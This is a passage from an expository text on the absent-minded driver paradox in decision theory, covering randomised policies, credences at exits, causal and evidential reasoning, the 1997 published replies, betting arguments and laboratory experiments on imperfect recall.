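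He also has a reason to abandon a policy of leaving. If he always leaves when he sees an exit, he would have left at the first one, so this must be the first, and he should continue. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that his reasoning has become circular. Even if he supposes that he controls only what he does at this exit, he has a reason to do the opposite of what he expects to do at the other. If he expects to continue there, leaving here is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1. If he expects to leave there, he must be at the first exit, where leaving is worth 0 and continuing is worth 4, because it takes him to the exit for home.

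Piccione and Rubinstein see a conflict here between keeping to a good plan when nothing has changed and always choosing the act with the highest expected payoff given one's current beliefs. In *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry found the version without randomising not particularly interesting, but Piccione and Rubinstein replied that the paradox is at full strength in that version.

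### What the coin adds

Now give him a coin with an adjustable bias, which he tosses afresh at each exit, and let *p* be the probability that he continues. He leaves at the first exit with probability 1 − *p*, gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and ends up at the motel with probability *p*². His expected payoff is therefore

*p*² + 4*p*(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3*p*².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6*p*, which is zero at *p* = 2/3, where the expected payoff is 4/3. In nine trips, he ends up on average in the disastrous area three times, at home twice and at the motel four times. Even a fair coin would give him an expected payoff of 5/4, which is more than he can get without randomizing.

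The gain comes entirely from the trips that end at home. As in the two identical rooms, a single toss before he sets off would not help. Halpern and Pass note that a driver who decides this way never gets home, so his expected payoff cannot exceed 1.

Without absentmindedness, the driver would gain nothing by tossing a coin, because his expected payoff would be linear in the probability of continuing at each exit. With absentmindedness, he continues with the same probability *p* at both exits, and his expected payoff is *p* × (4 − 3*p*). The factor 4 − 3*p* is his expected payoff once he has passed the first exit. It is larger when *p* is small, because he is then more likely to leave at the second exit.

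Piccione and Rubinstein also prove a converse, that for any tree with absentmindedness, some payoffs make randomising strictly better than not randomising. They pick an endpoint, such as the driver's home, that the agent can reach only by acting differently on two visits to the same information set, and make it worth 1 and all the others 0. An agent who never randomises cannot reach that endpoint, while one who gives every act some probability sometimes will.

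### Second thoughts at an exit

The coin makes the plan better but does not stop the driver from wanting to change it. Suppose he is following the plan with *p* = 2/3 and comes to an exit. Let *a* be his credence that it is the first. He considers switching to a new value of *p*, and assumes that he will use it both here and at any exit still to come. If this is the first exit, the whole trip is ahead of him, and the new policy is worth *p*² + 4*p*(1 − *p*). If it is the second, he has one choice left, and the new policy is worth *p* + 4(1 − *p*). His expected payoff is

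*a*[*p*² + 4*p*(1 − *p*)] + (1 − *a*)[*p* + 4(1 − *p*)].

This multiplies out to 4(1 − *a*) + (7*a* − 3)*p* − 3*ap*², which is highest at

*p* = (7*a* − 3)/6*a*,

or at 0 if *a* is below 3/7. The answer matches the plan only if *a* is 1. At the second exit he would want to leave for certain, so any credence that he is already there pulls *p* down. Piccione and Rubinstein consider it unreasonable for him to be certain that he is at the first exit.

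If he uses thirding, he weights each exit by how often he visits it. He always reaches the first and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so the odds that he is at the first are three to two and *a* is 3/5. The best new value of *p* is then 1/3. Schwarz (2008) calculates in *The Absentminded Driver* that a driver at an exit expects 9/5 from this change and only 8/5 from keeping to the plan. But a driver who continued with probability 1/3 at both exits would average just 1, the same as if he always drove on to the motel.

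He also has reason to revise again. The credence of 3/5 came from a policy of continuing with probability 2/3, and a driver who continues only a third of the time reaches the second exit less often. His credence in the first exit should now be 3/4, which makes the best *p* equal to 1/2. In general, if he has been continuing with probability *q*, then *a* = 1/(1 + *q*), and putting this into the formula gives

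*p* = 2/3 − *q*/2.

If he starts from 2/3, he revises to 1/3, then 1/2, then 5/12 and so on, halving his distance from 4/9 each time. The only probability he has no reason to revise is 4/9. Judged in advance, that policy is worth 96/81, or about 1.19, which is less than the plan's 108/81 and less than even the fair coin is worth.

Piccione and Rubinstein call a policy *time consistent* if, at every information set the agent reaches while following it, no other policy for the rest of the problem has a higher expected payoff, given beliefs that fit the policy he is following. For the driver, the only time-consistent policy is to continue with probability 4/9, but the only optimal one is to continue with probability 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein caution that this test assumes he can commit now to what he will do at the next exit. If he knows he may change his mind again there, it is naive of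 him to count on the new policy.

In their reply to critics, they illustrate the same problem with a computer program that works out the rational policy at each exit. The driver can then type Y to follow the result, or N to erase the program and continue from then on with some stated probability *p*\*. Suppose the program's answer is 2/3 and he believes that he typed Y at any earlier exit. Keeping the program is worth 8/5 to him, and replacing it is worth 8/5 + 6*p*\*/5 − 9*p*\*²/5, which is larger for every *p*\* between 0 and 2/3. He therefore prefers to type N for those values, although it seems that a rational driver should type Y whatever *p*\* is, since the program has just given him the rational answer. He prefers Y for every other *p*\* only if the program's answer is 4/9.

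A different rule for his beliefs changes the numbers but doesn't remove the conflict, at least if he still trusts the coin's stated bias at each exit. Under double halving, a trip that passes both exits gets no extra weight, so *a* = 1 − *p*/2. At the planned *p* = 2/3, *a* is also 2/3 and the best revised *p* is 5/12. The revisions settle at *p* = 1/2, which is worth 5/4.

The conflict can also arise when the best plan uses no coin. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, the agent turns left or right at two junctions that he cannot tell apart, and then at a third that he can recognise. Turning left every time is worth 1, turning left, then right, then right is worth 3, and every other route is worth 0. The best plan in advance is to turn left every time, even if he has a coin. But when he reaches one of the first two junctions, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either. Turning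 right from then on gets him 3 if he is at the second and 0 if he is at the first, so he expects 1.5 from switching and only 1 from keeping to the plan.

So far the driver has kept his credence fixed while comparing different values of *p*. He could instead take each value he considers as evidence about where he is, as EDT suggests. The more inclined he is to continue, the more likely it is that he has already passed the first exit. Putting *a* = 1/(1 + *p*) into his expected payoff before he maximises it gives

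(8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*),

which is highest when *p* is the square root of 7/3 minus 1, or about 0.53.

Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, reach the same number without relying on EDT. They combine the three possible destinations with two time periods to get six possibilities. When the driver sees an exit, he can rule out the possibility that it is the second period and he has already left at the first exit. He then updates his beliefs by the standard Bayesian rule and picks the best *p*. On this account, he learns something from seeing an exit, so a change of plan need not be a fault in his reasoning.

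In the EDT version, the driver combines EDT with thirding, as Beauty did when she paid too much for her coupons, and he seems to make the same mistake. A commenter on Wei Dai's forum post *The Absent-Minded Driver* points out that the calculation counts a trip past both exits twice, although the driver receives its payoff only once.

### Changing one act only

A driver who uses CDT strictly assumes less. He can decide what to do at this exit, and he takes as given that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other, whatever he does now. With *a* = 3/5, his two acts compare as follows.

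- Leaving is worth 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, so he expects 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.
- Continuing at the first exit takes him to the second, where he gets the motel with probability 2/3 and home with probability 1/3, for an average of 2. Continuing at the second exit gets him 1. He expects 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

Since neither act is better, he has no reason to depart from the plan. Any other policy would give him one. If he expects to continue at the other exit with a probability above 2/3, leaving looks better here, and if he expects a lower probability, continuing looks better.

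Piccione and Rubinstein treat the driver at each exit as a separate self, who assumes that the other self will follow the policy even if he departs from it. They call a policy *modified multiself consistent* if the driver at an exit expects no gain from departing from it, and they prove that every optimal policy has this property. Aumann and colleagues, who call the property action-optimality, think that this is the correct way to analyse the problem and that no paradox remains.

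We can see why it works for the driver by imagining that he raises *p* slightly at both exits. At the first exit, continuing is worth 2 more than leaving, and at the second it is worth 3 less. He always reaches the first but reaches the second only two thirds of the time, so the overall effect is proportional to 2 − 2/3 × 3, which is zero, as it should be at the top of the curve. The credences of 3/5 and 2/5 that thirding gives him at an exit are in the same proportion as the weights of 1 and 2/3, so the gains and losses also cancel when he uses those credences.

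With other credences, leaving and continuing are not worth the same. A driver who uses double halving gives probability 2/3 to being at the first exit. He expects 4/3 from leaving and 5/3 from continuing, so he departs from the plan. Thirding therefore fits CDT well here, as it did in Sleeping Beauty, but the plan is stable only in a weak sense. For a thirder, leaving and continuing are both worth 8/5, so every way of randomising between them is also worth 8/5, and he has no positive reason to continue with probability 2/3. Schwarz finds this unsatisfying. The driver is indifferent only if he is sure that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit, but he would be just as indifferent there, so it is hard to see what makes him sure.

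The three ways of reasoning at an exit, all with thirding, lead to these results:

| What the driver takes his choice to affect | Probability of continuing | Expected payoff at an exit | Average payoff per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| His acts from here on | 4/9 | 1.64 | 1.19 |
| His acts at both exits, and his credence about where he is | 0.53 | 1.67 | 1.28 |
| His present act only | 2/3 | 1.60 | 1.33 |

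### Why the trip seems worth more on the road

In every row, even the last, where he keeps to the best plan, the driver at an exit expects more than he gets on average. According to Grove and Halpern, whom Piccione and Rubinstein quote in their reply, the driver in the bar would consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip. Once he reached an exit, he would refuse it, although he knew all along that he would get there.

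We can find the reason in the nine typical trips. Three end at the first exit with a payoff of 0, two end at home with 4 each, and four end at the motel with 1 each. The total is 12, for an average of 12/9 = 4/3 per trip. But the driver sees an exit fifteen times, once on each of the three short trips and twice on each of the other six. If he wrote down the current trip's final payoff at every exit, he would write 0 three times, 4 four times and 1 eight times. The total would be 24, for an average of 24/15 = 8/5 per exit. This average is higher because the trips with better payoffs pass two exits, so they are counted twice.

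This also happens to someone who has no plan to change, so it has nothing to do with changing a plan. In *The Forgetful Passenger* by Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), a car leaves the highway with probability 1/2 at each of two exits. The passenger has no control over the car and cannot tell the exits apart. At the start, he assigns a probability of 1/4 to passing both exits. When he is at an exit, this rises to 1/3.

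Suppose that at the start, and again at every exit, someone offers the driver a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if the car passes both exits. He refuses it at the start, where he would lose $5 on average, and buys it at an exit, where he expects to gain $3.33. Both choices are right, although they look inconsistent. If he buys at every exit he reaches, he loses $30 half the time, loses $60 a quarter of the time and gains $140 a quarter of the time, so he makes $5 on average. Tickets bought at the first exit lose money on average, but those bought at the second make more than enough to cover the loss. He refuses at the start because his odds of passing both exits are the same there as at the first exit.

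Grove and Halpern (1997), in *On the Expected Value of Games with Absentmindedness*, go further and argue that the value of a game to an absent-minded player in the middle of it is not well defined. They compare two ways of assigning probabilities. If the driver gives each trip its prior probability and divides this among the exits on it, the trip is worth 4/3 at an exit, the same as in the bar. If he weights each visit to an exit equally, it is worth 8/5.

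Schwarz prefers to count each trip once, which is the halfer's approach, and concludes that halfers face no paradox. But on this approach, oddly, a driver who learns that he is at the first exit must lower his credence that he is about to continue to 1/2, even though he is about to toss a coin with a 2/3 chance of making him continue. Lewis accepted the same kind of result when he let Beauty's credence in heads rise to 2/3 on Monday.

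The average the driver should use depends on what someone offers him. Suppose a dealer at every exit sells him a ticket that pays whatever the trip turns out to be worth. The fair price is 8/5, because in nine trips he would pay 24 for fifteen tickets and collect 24. In the bar, where he can buy only one ticket per trip, the fair price is 4/3.

Suppose the dealer instead offers him 3/2 to give up the trip. A driver who expects to refuse at every exit values the trip at 8/5, so he refuses and averages 4/3. He would do better to accept, because he always reaches the first exit and would collect 3/2 every time. This offer differs from the tickets because he can give up a trip only once, whereas he can buy two tickets on a long trip.

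## The dispute over the driver: what a choice at one exit controls

*Games and Economic Behavior* published Piccione and Rubinstein's paper in 1997, with several replies and a response to them in the same issue. In *More Absentmindedness*, Lipman (1997) found it hard to believe that the driver problem, with one player and one information set, could inspire so many ideas. Most of the replies defended the plan of continuing with probability 2/3, but for different reasons.

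In their response, Piccione and Rubinstein sort the replies by two questions: whether there is a planning stage, in which the driver settles on a policy before he sets out, and whether his choice at one exit also settles what he does at the other. The driver who wanted to change his mind on the road answered yes to both. He had made a plan in the bar, and he supposed that a new policy adopted at one exit would also govern any later exit.

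### Control over one exit

Aumann, Hart and Perry deny that he has this control. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, they claim that a driver at one exit can determine what he does there, but not what he does at the other exit. They also claim he knows that whatever reasoning is right at one exit is right at the other.

Suppose he continues with probability *p* here and expects to continue with probability *q* at the other exit. If this is the first exit, the trip is worth *p*(4 − 3*q*), and if it is the second, it is worth 4 − 3*p*. With thirding, the odds between the two are 1 to *q*, so his expected payoff is

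(4*p* + 4*q* − 6*pq*)/(1 + *q*).

The driver controls only this exit, so he varies *p* and holds *q* fixed. He must also end up with *p* equal to *q*, because the same reasoning applies at both exits. Only 2/3 meets both requirements, as with the CDT driver earlier.

The method works for other payoffs too. If the first exit is worth 1 instead of 0, the method gives 1/2, which is also the best plan. At 1/2, leaving and continuing are both worth 2. In a 2008 draft, Schwarz mistakenly suggests that the method finds no answer in this case.

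More seriously, a bad policy can pass the same test. Suppose the first exit is worth 20, the second 10 and the end of the highway 50. The best policy is always to continue. But a driver who expects to leave at the other exit must be at the first one now, and continuing would only take him to the second, where he would leave for 10. So he leaves now, as he expected to, and gets 20.

Aumann and colleagues accept that reasoning at an exit may not lead to the best policy. They say an absent-minded driver can coordinate his choices only before he starts out. Their account therefore depends on the planning stage. A driver at an exit can confirm a good plan but may have no way to find one, so the account is less helpful to a driver who reaches an exit without a plan.

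Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) extend this approach to all finite games and show that equilibria of this kind always exist. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) applies it to a bargainer who cannot tell how far the negotiations have gone. The policy that is best for the bargainer in advance is also best at every later point, so an analyst can find it without working out the bargainer's beliefs about the time.

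### Two agents in one car

In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Gilboa argues that theorists can and should draw decision problems so that no information set contains two points on the same path. He drops the planning stage and replaces the driver with two agents who have the same payoffs. Chance determines which one reaches the first exit. Each agent acts at most once and takes the other's policy as given.

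An agent's beliefs then follow from ordinary probability. Half the time he comes first and is certain to act. The other half he comes second and acts only if his partner has continued, which happens with probability *q*. So when he finds himself at an exit, the odds that it is the first are 1 to *q*, the same as with thirding.

Gilboa's game also avoids a difficulty that Schwarz finds in the single-driver calculation. The driver's credence about where he is depends on how likely he was to continue at the first exit. But he may be at the first exit now, so it isn't clear that he can hold that probability fixed while varying his present choice. In the game with two agents, each agent's credence depends on the other's probability of continuing, which he can hold fixed while varying his own choice.

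A pair of policies is an equilibrium if neither agent can gain by changing only his own policy. The game has exactly one symmetric equilibrium, in which both agents continue with probability 2/3. It also has an asymmetric equilibrium, in which one agent always leaves and the other always continues. If the leaver comes first, they get 0, and if the continuer comes first, they get home and receive 4. The average is 2, well above the 4/3 that the best plan gives the driver.

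As in the two identical rooms, indistinguishable copies cannot reach this equilibrium, so Gilboa has to select the symmetric one. The natural reason to select it is that the same reasoning applies at both exits. Lipman considers his argument essentially the same as that of Aumann and colleagues.

Piccione and Rubinstein object that the game matches neither the physical situation nor any reasonable way of perceiving it. They find it hard to believe that a driver would think of himself as two selves, each equally likely to go first and each taking the other's choice as given. Describing the problem in terms of agents also rules out by definition the possibility they wanted to examine, which is that the driver controls his later acts.

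*On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) distinguishes the story of the driver from the tree that represents it. A theory can exclude trees in which a path crosses the same information set twice without implying that the story is contradictory. Gilboa can therefore redraw the tree, but the new tree must still fit a story in which one person, with one way of deciding, reaches both exits.

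### What the plan has already settled

Other positions lie between controlling one act and controlling everything from here on. *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall* (Battigalli, 1997) develops one from an example without absentmindedness. A player can take 3 or enter a game. If she enters, she receives 2 and sees the result of what amounts to a fair coin toss. She can then stop and keep the 2, or risk it by going on. If she goes on, she forgets the result and has to guess it. A correct guess pays 5 on heads and 6 on tails, and a wrong one leaves her with nothing.

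Her best plan is to enter, stop if she sees heads, go on if she sees tails, and then guess tails. This is worth an average of 4. But when she sees heads, she may be tempted to go on and guess heads for 5. Battigalli asks how she could carry this out. When she comes to guess, she will have no sign that she departed from the plan. She will assume that she followed it, conclude that the coin landed tails, and guess wrong.

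On Battigalli's view, a player who reconsiders her plan controls her present act and her acts at any information set that the plan would never have reached. Elsewhere she should expect to follow the plan. She then has no reason to abandon any optimal plan, but the same is true of some worse plans. One example is the plan to go on after heads, stop after tails and guess heads, which is worth only 3.5. The driver's plan may take him to either exit, so he controls only his act at the exit he is at and has no reason to abandon 2/3.

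Piccione and Rubinstein agree that this suits a team with poor communication, but someone who cannot pass on facts may still be able to pass on orders. They imagine an officer who can see the battlefield but cannot describe the enemy's position to the artillery officer. The first officer may still be able to send a message to open fire. Similarly, someone who forgets the coin toss might remember deciding to guess heads.

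This reply works better for Battigalli's player than for the driver. If the driver changes his policy at the first exit and remembers doing so at the second, he can work out that he is at the second, and he should leave. To control a later exit without learning where he is, he needs something that changes his behaviour without giving him a memory of the change, such as a device that resets his coin.

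In another of the 1997 replies, Joseph Halpern lets the driver review the whole trip but assumes that any review happens at the first exit. The driver then faces the same problem as in the bar and reaches the same answer. Piccione and Rubinstein find this assumption hard to justify. The driver might infer from his wish to change the plan that he must be at the first exit, because he would have changed it at the first opportunity, but then he should also be able to infer something from having no wish to change it.

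The inference is unstable in any case. Once the driver concludes from his wish to change policy that he is at the first exit, 2/3 is again the best policy and he no longer wishes to change. Halpern's paper also proposes a richer model that specifies what a player knows about the strategy he is using. That proposal seems more useful here, because an information set shows which exits the driver cannot tell apart but not whether he remembers changing his policy.

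### Why a change of mind would happen only once

The accounts compare as follows.

| Account | Planning stage | What the driver can change at an exit | Probability of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccione and Rubinstein's original test | Yes | This act and any later one | 4/9 |
| Aumann and colleagues | Yes | This act only | 2/3 |
| Gilboa | No | This act only | 2/3 |
| Battigalli | Yes | This act, and acts at points the plan would not reach | 2/3 |
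| Halpern | Yes | The whole policy, at the first exit only | 2/3 |

Piccione and Rubinstein are not surprised that adding specific assumptions makes the paradox disappear. They note that these scholars disagreed about which assumptions to add, and see no reason to treat any one set as the only correct reading of the problem.

Aumann and colleagues think the driver would need a kind of wizardry to control the other exit. Piccione and Rubinstein direct their main argument at this view. They ask what "mysterious psychic process" would convince him that changing his present act is a single event and no evidence about his future behaviour. He knows that identical circumstances will recur if he continues, so if he finds a good reason to leave now, he should expect to find it just as good at the next exit.

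This is a strong reply. Aumann and colleagues say the same reasoning holds at both exits. They use this to decide what the driver should expect of himself at the other exit, but set it aside when he considers acting differently at this one. A causal decision theorist can defend this, because his choice at one exit does not cause his choice at the other. An evidential decision theorist will think the driver has ignored relevant evidence. So the disagreement about the driver is partly a disagreement between causal and evidential decision theory.

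However, the argument does not support 4/9. If the circumstances may recur, they may also have occurred already, so a change of mind now is evidence about an earlier exit as well as a later one. Piccione and Rubinstein's driver applies his new policy to any later exit but doesn't revise his credence that he has passed an earlier one. If he revised it while comparing policies, he would choose 0.53 as a thirder. If he counted each trip once, as a halfer does, he would again maximise 4*p* − 3*p*² and keep to 2/3.

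The best defence of 4/9 is that a present decision can cause later acts but not earlier ones. This defence requires a mechanism, such as the computer program that the driver can erase and replace for the rest of the trip. Aumann and colleagues complained that Piccione and Rubinstein had never given an explicit scenario that shows a paradox. Piccione and Rubinstein answered that it would be equally hard to produce the barber who shaves all those, and only those, who do not shave themselves. The comparison makes their case look weaker than it is, because that barber cannot exist, while someone could write the program.

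They end without choosing a solution. They say decision theory can clarify the logic of several reasonable analyses but cannot give a sharp answer. They agree with Lipman that there is no one true way to model how a forgetful agent sees its situation, and with Ken Binmore that the right approach will stay mysterious until theorists have satisfactory models of how the players compute their decisions. For the driver, such a model would have to specify whether a new decision made at one exit also applies at later exits.

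### Tickets that change in value while the plan stays the same

Grove and Halpern pointed out a separate source of confusion, which is that the trip can look more valuable from an exit than from the bar. Aumann and colleagues used the example of the forgetful passenger to show that this is no reason to change the plan. The passenger refuses the $30 ticket at the start and buys it at an exit, but if asked at the start, he would have said that he should buy it at the exits.

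Buying is also the better act at each exit, whatever he does at the other, so his plan for the exits agrees with his choice at them. A ticket bought at the start does differ in value from one bought at an exit, but there is no reason why the two values should be equal.

A probability can change predictably even without absentmindedness. In a second example from Aumann and colleagues, the passenger's probability of reaching the prize is 1/3 at the start and is certain to become 1/2 later. Three equally likely routes are enough to produce these numbers. One passes a church, one passes a bridge, and one passes the church and then the bridge. Only the third leads to the prize, and at the bridge the passenger cannot remember whether he has seen the church.

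At either landmark, the passenger is equally likely to be on the third route, which has the prize, or on one other route. A ticket that pays $100 for the prize is therefore worth $33.33 at the start and $50 at a landmark, although he knew he would come to at least one. If he buys a ticket for $50 at every landmark, he loses $50 on each of the first two routes and gains $100 on the third, where, as with the car, he has two chances to buy. He therefore breaks even on average.

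### Instability with and without a coin

Most later writers have also tried to show that the driver's choice at an exit need not conflict with his plan. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (Rabinowicz 2003) accepts that the driver evaluates policies differently at an exit, but denies that this gives him a reason to break his resolution. On Milano and Perea's account of the argument, the driver at an exit realises that he may already be at the second, in which case he can no longer carry out a whole policy. He is therefore no longer choosing among the options he had in the bar, as he knew would happen. Rabinowicz reaches much the same diagnosis as Aumann and colleagues by a somewhat different analysis.

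Board (2003), in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, shows that whether planning and acting agree depends on the structure of the driver's information. In the standard problem, information sets divide the decision points into separate groups. Board drops this requirement and constructs a case where the best plan is no longer the best choice on the road. Board also shows that an agent with more information can do worse than one with less.

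A variant of the driver's problem shows how the plan can fail. In this variant, the end of the highway is worth −1, and the driver recognises the second exit when he is there, but at the first exit he cannot rule out being at the second. His best plan is to continue at the first exit and leave at the second, which gets him home every time. At the first exit, however, he gives each exit a credence of 1/2 if he weights them by how often he reaches them. Leaving then has an expected value of 2 and continuing 1.5, so he leaves and gets 0.

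He could avoid this mistake by noticing that he would recognise the second exit if he were there. So a driver would make the mistake only if he drew no conclusions from not knowing where he is. The ordinary absent-minded driver can't work out where he is this way, because the two exits look the same to him.

In *Lost memories and useless coins*, Schwarz combines thirding and halving with CDT and EDT and gets four different solutions. Without a coin, an EDT driver keeps to the best plan and continues. A CDT driver still has a reason to do the opposite of what he expects to do at the other exit. According to Milano and Perea's account of Schwarz's analysis, the CDT driver may end up undecided, with a credence of either 2/3 or 4/5, depending on a further assumption, that he will continue.

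Such numbers can come from the driver's uncertainty about what he will do. Let *x* be his credence, before he takes account of being at an exit, that he is disposed to continue. For a thirder, leaving is worth 4*x*/(1 + *x*) and continuing is worth (4 − 2*x*)/(1 + *x*), which are equal at *x* = 2/3. For a halfer, the values are 2*x* and 4 − 3*x*, which are equal at *x* = 4/5. In both cases the probability describes his uncertainty and he has not decided to toss anything, so it can't serve as an instruction in the way the coin's bias can.

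With a coin, the CDT driver's analysis resembles that of Aumann and colleagues and leads to 2/3. But Schwarz argues in a blog post, *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*, that on one reading of the case the problem stays unstable even if the driver can randomise. He compares unstable problems to the story of a man trying to avoid Death, who is an excellent predictor of where people will be. Whichever city the man decides on, his decision is evidence that Death is waiting there, so he wishes he had chosen the other.

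### A series of losing bets

Milano and Perea think the driver should change his plan. They argue that continuing with probability 0.53 is the only choice that is best for him when he sees an exit and also protects him from Dutch books like those offered to Beauty. Their paper is therefore an exception to the general defence of 2/3.

Milano and Perea consider bets on whether the driver avoids the disastrous area, either by getting home or by reaching the motel. A bookmaker offers him one bet before the trip and another at every exit. He reaches two exits on a safe trip, so he takes the exit bet twice on a safe trip and once otherwise. Milano and Perea prove that he is protected against such bets if and only if his odds of a safe trip double when he sees an exit. Standard Bayesian updating in their model doubles the odds.

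A driver who keeps to 2/3 also passes this test. In the bar, his odds of a safe trip are two to one. Of the fifteen exits he sees in nine typical trips, twelve are on safe trips, so at an exit his odds are four to one. Any policy that sometimes continues and sometimes leaves passes too, provided he updates like a thirder. The theorem therefore supports an updating rule but gives no reason to prefer 0.53 to 2/3.

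It can even count against changing the plan. Suppose the driver expects in the bar to follow 2/3 but switches to 0.53 when he sees an exit, and assumes he did the same at any earlier one. In the bar, he accepts a bet that wins 20 if the trip is safe and loses 30 if it is not. At each exit he reaches, his odds of a safe trip are only about 2.23 to one, so he also accepts a bet that loses 11 if the trip is safe and wins 25 if it is not. On a safe trip he reaches both exits, makes the second bet twice and loses 2 overall. On any other trip he makes it once and loses 5 overall. He can avoid these losses by foreseeing the switch, but a driver who never switches doesn't need to.

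Milano and Perea also treat betting and driving differently in their proof. They assume that the driver considers only the bet in front of him, because he has no immediate control over his bet at the other exit. When he chooses how to drive, however, he compares policies as if the same probability applied at both exits. If he thought about driving the way he thinks about betting, he would find it better to continue whenever he expected to continue with probability 0.53 at the other exit, and only a 2/3 probability of continuing would be stable.

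They link the two choices because they object, as Piccione and Rubinstein do, to splitting the driver into independent agents. Both agents would be stages of one person with the same powers of reasoning. But that reason applies to the bets as well. A halfer who counts his bets at both exits is also protected, because he doubles the stakes on a safe trip instead of doubling its odds. With EDT, he also keeps to 2/3.

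Milano and Perea accept the odd conclusion that the driver cannot rationally commit himself to either 2/3 or 0.53. If he committed to 2/3, he would regret it at an exit, where he expects about 0.07 more from 0.53. In the bar, he already prefers 2/3 to 0.53, because it is worth about 0.06 more per trip. This argument gives a lot of weight to what he expects at an exit, considering that the average used there counts every longer trip twice. Wei Dai's updateless driver would follow the policy that is best in advance and have nothing to regret.

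Milano and Perea also propose a version of the story in which the conflict disappears. The driver doesn't know beforehand which exits, if any, he will fail to notice, and he drives straight past any he doesn't notice. Planning to leave gets him home if he misses only the first exit and to the motel if he misses both. This plan is better than continuing if four times the probability of missing only the first, plus the probability of missing both, is more than 1.

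When the driver notices an exit, he learns that he hasn't missed both. This rules out a case where leaving and continuing would have the same result, so his preference doesn't change. The model is consistent, but it changes the problem. In the model, a driver who plans to leave acts on that plan only once, at the first exit he notices, whereas the original driver's policy may apply at two exits that he notices equally well.

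### Drivers in the laboratory

Economists have also tested how people behave in the driver's situation. Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, argued that standard experimental methods could not make people absent-minded or check whether they were, so they tested Gilboa's game instead, with two people playing the two agents. When they repeatedly matched players with new partners at random, the results strongly supported the symmetric equilibrium, which matches the driver's best plan.

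Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2013), in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, report that players in Huck and Müller's experiment also learned to coordinate on the asymmetric equilibrium after repeated play. One would expect this from partners who can learn each other's roles. The result shows how important it is to keep the agents indistinguishable, but the experiment doesn't test whether one person changes a plan, since Huck and Müller didn't ask anyone to make one.

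In 2009, Cary Deck and Sudipta Sarangi induced forgetting by showing people many driving maps, giving them five seconds for each choice, and adding a matching task to overload their memories. People left the highway more often than the best policy recommends. However, in the planning stage they had to make the same choice, "exit" or "continue", for both exits, while on the road they could vary their choice from one exit to the next. Because the two stages offered different policies, people could choose differently in them without changing their minds.

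Levati and colleagues corrected this in an experiment with 144 students in Jena. Students made each choice by deciding the mixture of 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue" in an imaginary urn, from which a computer drew one. In the planning stage, they chose one mixture for each of 56 maps, and the computer drew separately at each exit. In the action stage, they saw 72 maps twice each, in four background colours and with no time limit. The mixture they chose at the first viewing applied to the map's first exit, and the one they chose at the second viewing applied to its second exit. They saw each map again even if they had already left, so their second choice did not always affect the payoff.

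The action stage had four versions, with 36 students in each. In two, the students had to rely on their failing memories. In the other two, the computer randomly decided which of a student's two choices applied to which exit, so even a student with a perfect memory could not have known which exit a choice was for. In one version of each pair, the students also guessed which exit they were at and bet on the guess.

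The memory overload seems to have worked fairly well. When students relied on memory, they picked the safest bet 85.2% of the time, compared with 80.7% when the exit was random and nobody could have known it. After adjusting for later rounds being more likely to show a second exit, Levati and colleagues estimate that real recall changed the probability of continuing by only two or three percentage points.

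Ten sets of payoffs had the structure of the driver's problem. One used the driver's own payoffs multiplied by ten, so the best plan was again to continue with probability 2/3. For that set, the average chances of continuing were:

| How the exits became indistinguishable | Guesses about the exit | Planning stage | Action stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory overload | Yes | 78% | 44% |
| Memory overload | No | 77% | 53% |
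| Random assignment | Yes | 74% | 69% |
| Random assignment | No | 80% | 76% |

The average was lower in the action stage for all ten sets of payoffs in all four versions, and 37 of the 40 differences were statistically significant at the 10% level. Across the ten sets, the students' probability of continuing in the action stage was 69% of their planned probability under memory overload and 85% under random assignment. Under a time-consistent policy, as Piccione and Rubinstein define it, it would have been two thirds of the best planned probability. The memory overload results are close to this, but the random assignment results are not, and random assignment gives better control over what the students could know.

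Some of the students' behaviour fits neither side of the theoretical dispute. In the version with random assignment and guesses, a guess about the exit was no better than a coin toss. Yet with the driver's payoffs, students continued with probability 75% when they guessed they were at the first exit and 59% when they guessed the second. They seem to have acted partly as if they knew their guesses were right. In a control problem, leaving paid 50 at the first exit and 10 at the second, and reaching the end paid 30, so students should always have left. But their average chance of continuing rose from 2% when planning to 23% when acting. Continuing would have been right only if they had known they were at the second exit.

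Another control used the payoffs of 20, 10 and 50. With these payoffs, a driver who expects to leave at the other exit does best to leave at this one, although always continuing is a far better policy. The students avoided the worse policy, continuing with probability 97% in planning and 95% in action. But they had already made a plan for the same payoffs, which is what Aumann and colleagues say a driver needs to coordinate.

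The experiment gives good evidence that people tend to leave more often when they choose on the road. The evidence about why is weaker, because every student completed the planning stage first, and practice or tiredness could have affected the later choices. The experiment also cannot show that changing the plan is rational. As in the original problem, a student who expects to follow the best policy at the other exit gets the same expected payoff from any probability of leaving at this one. Changing the plan may therefore look harmless to someone who considers one exit at a time, even though making the same change at both exits lowers the average payoff.

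## A three-action game: when choices that look right miss the best policy

The driver has one information set and one number to choose. With a second information set, an agent may have several policies that it sees no reason to change while following them, and some can be much worse than the best one. Tewolde and colleagues show this with a small game that has no other players and no chance moves.

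The agent first chooses L, C or R. L leads to a second point with the same three actions, which the agent cannot tell apart from the first. R at either point, or C at the first, leads to a last choice between X and Y, where the agent no longer knows how it got there. L or C at the second point ends the game with no payoff.

```
first point
├─ L ── second point
│        ├─ L ── 0
│        ├─ C ── 0
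│        └─ R ── last choice: X pays 5, Y pays 0
├─ C ── last choice: X pays 0, Y pays 0
└─ R ── last choice: X pays 0, Y pays 1
```

The first and second points form one information set, the opening choice, and the three last choices form another.

 A policy gives a probability to each of L, C and R at the opening choice, and to each of X and Y at the last. Only two endpoints pay anything, so the expected payoff is

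5 × P(L) × P(R) × P(X) + P(R) × P(Y).

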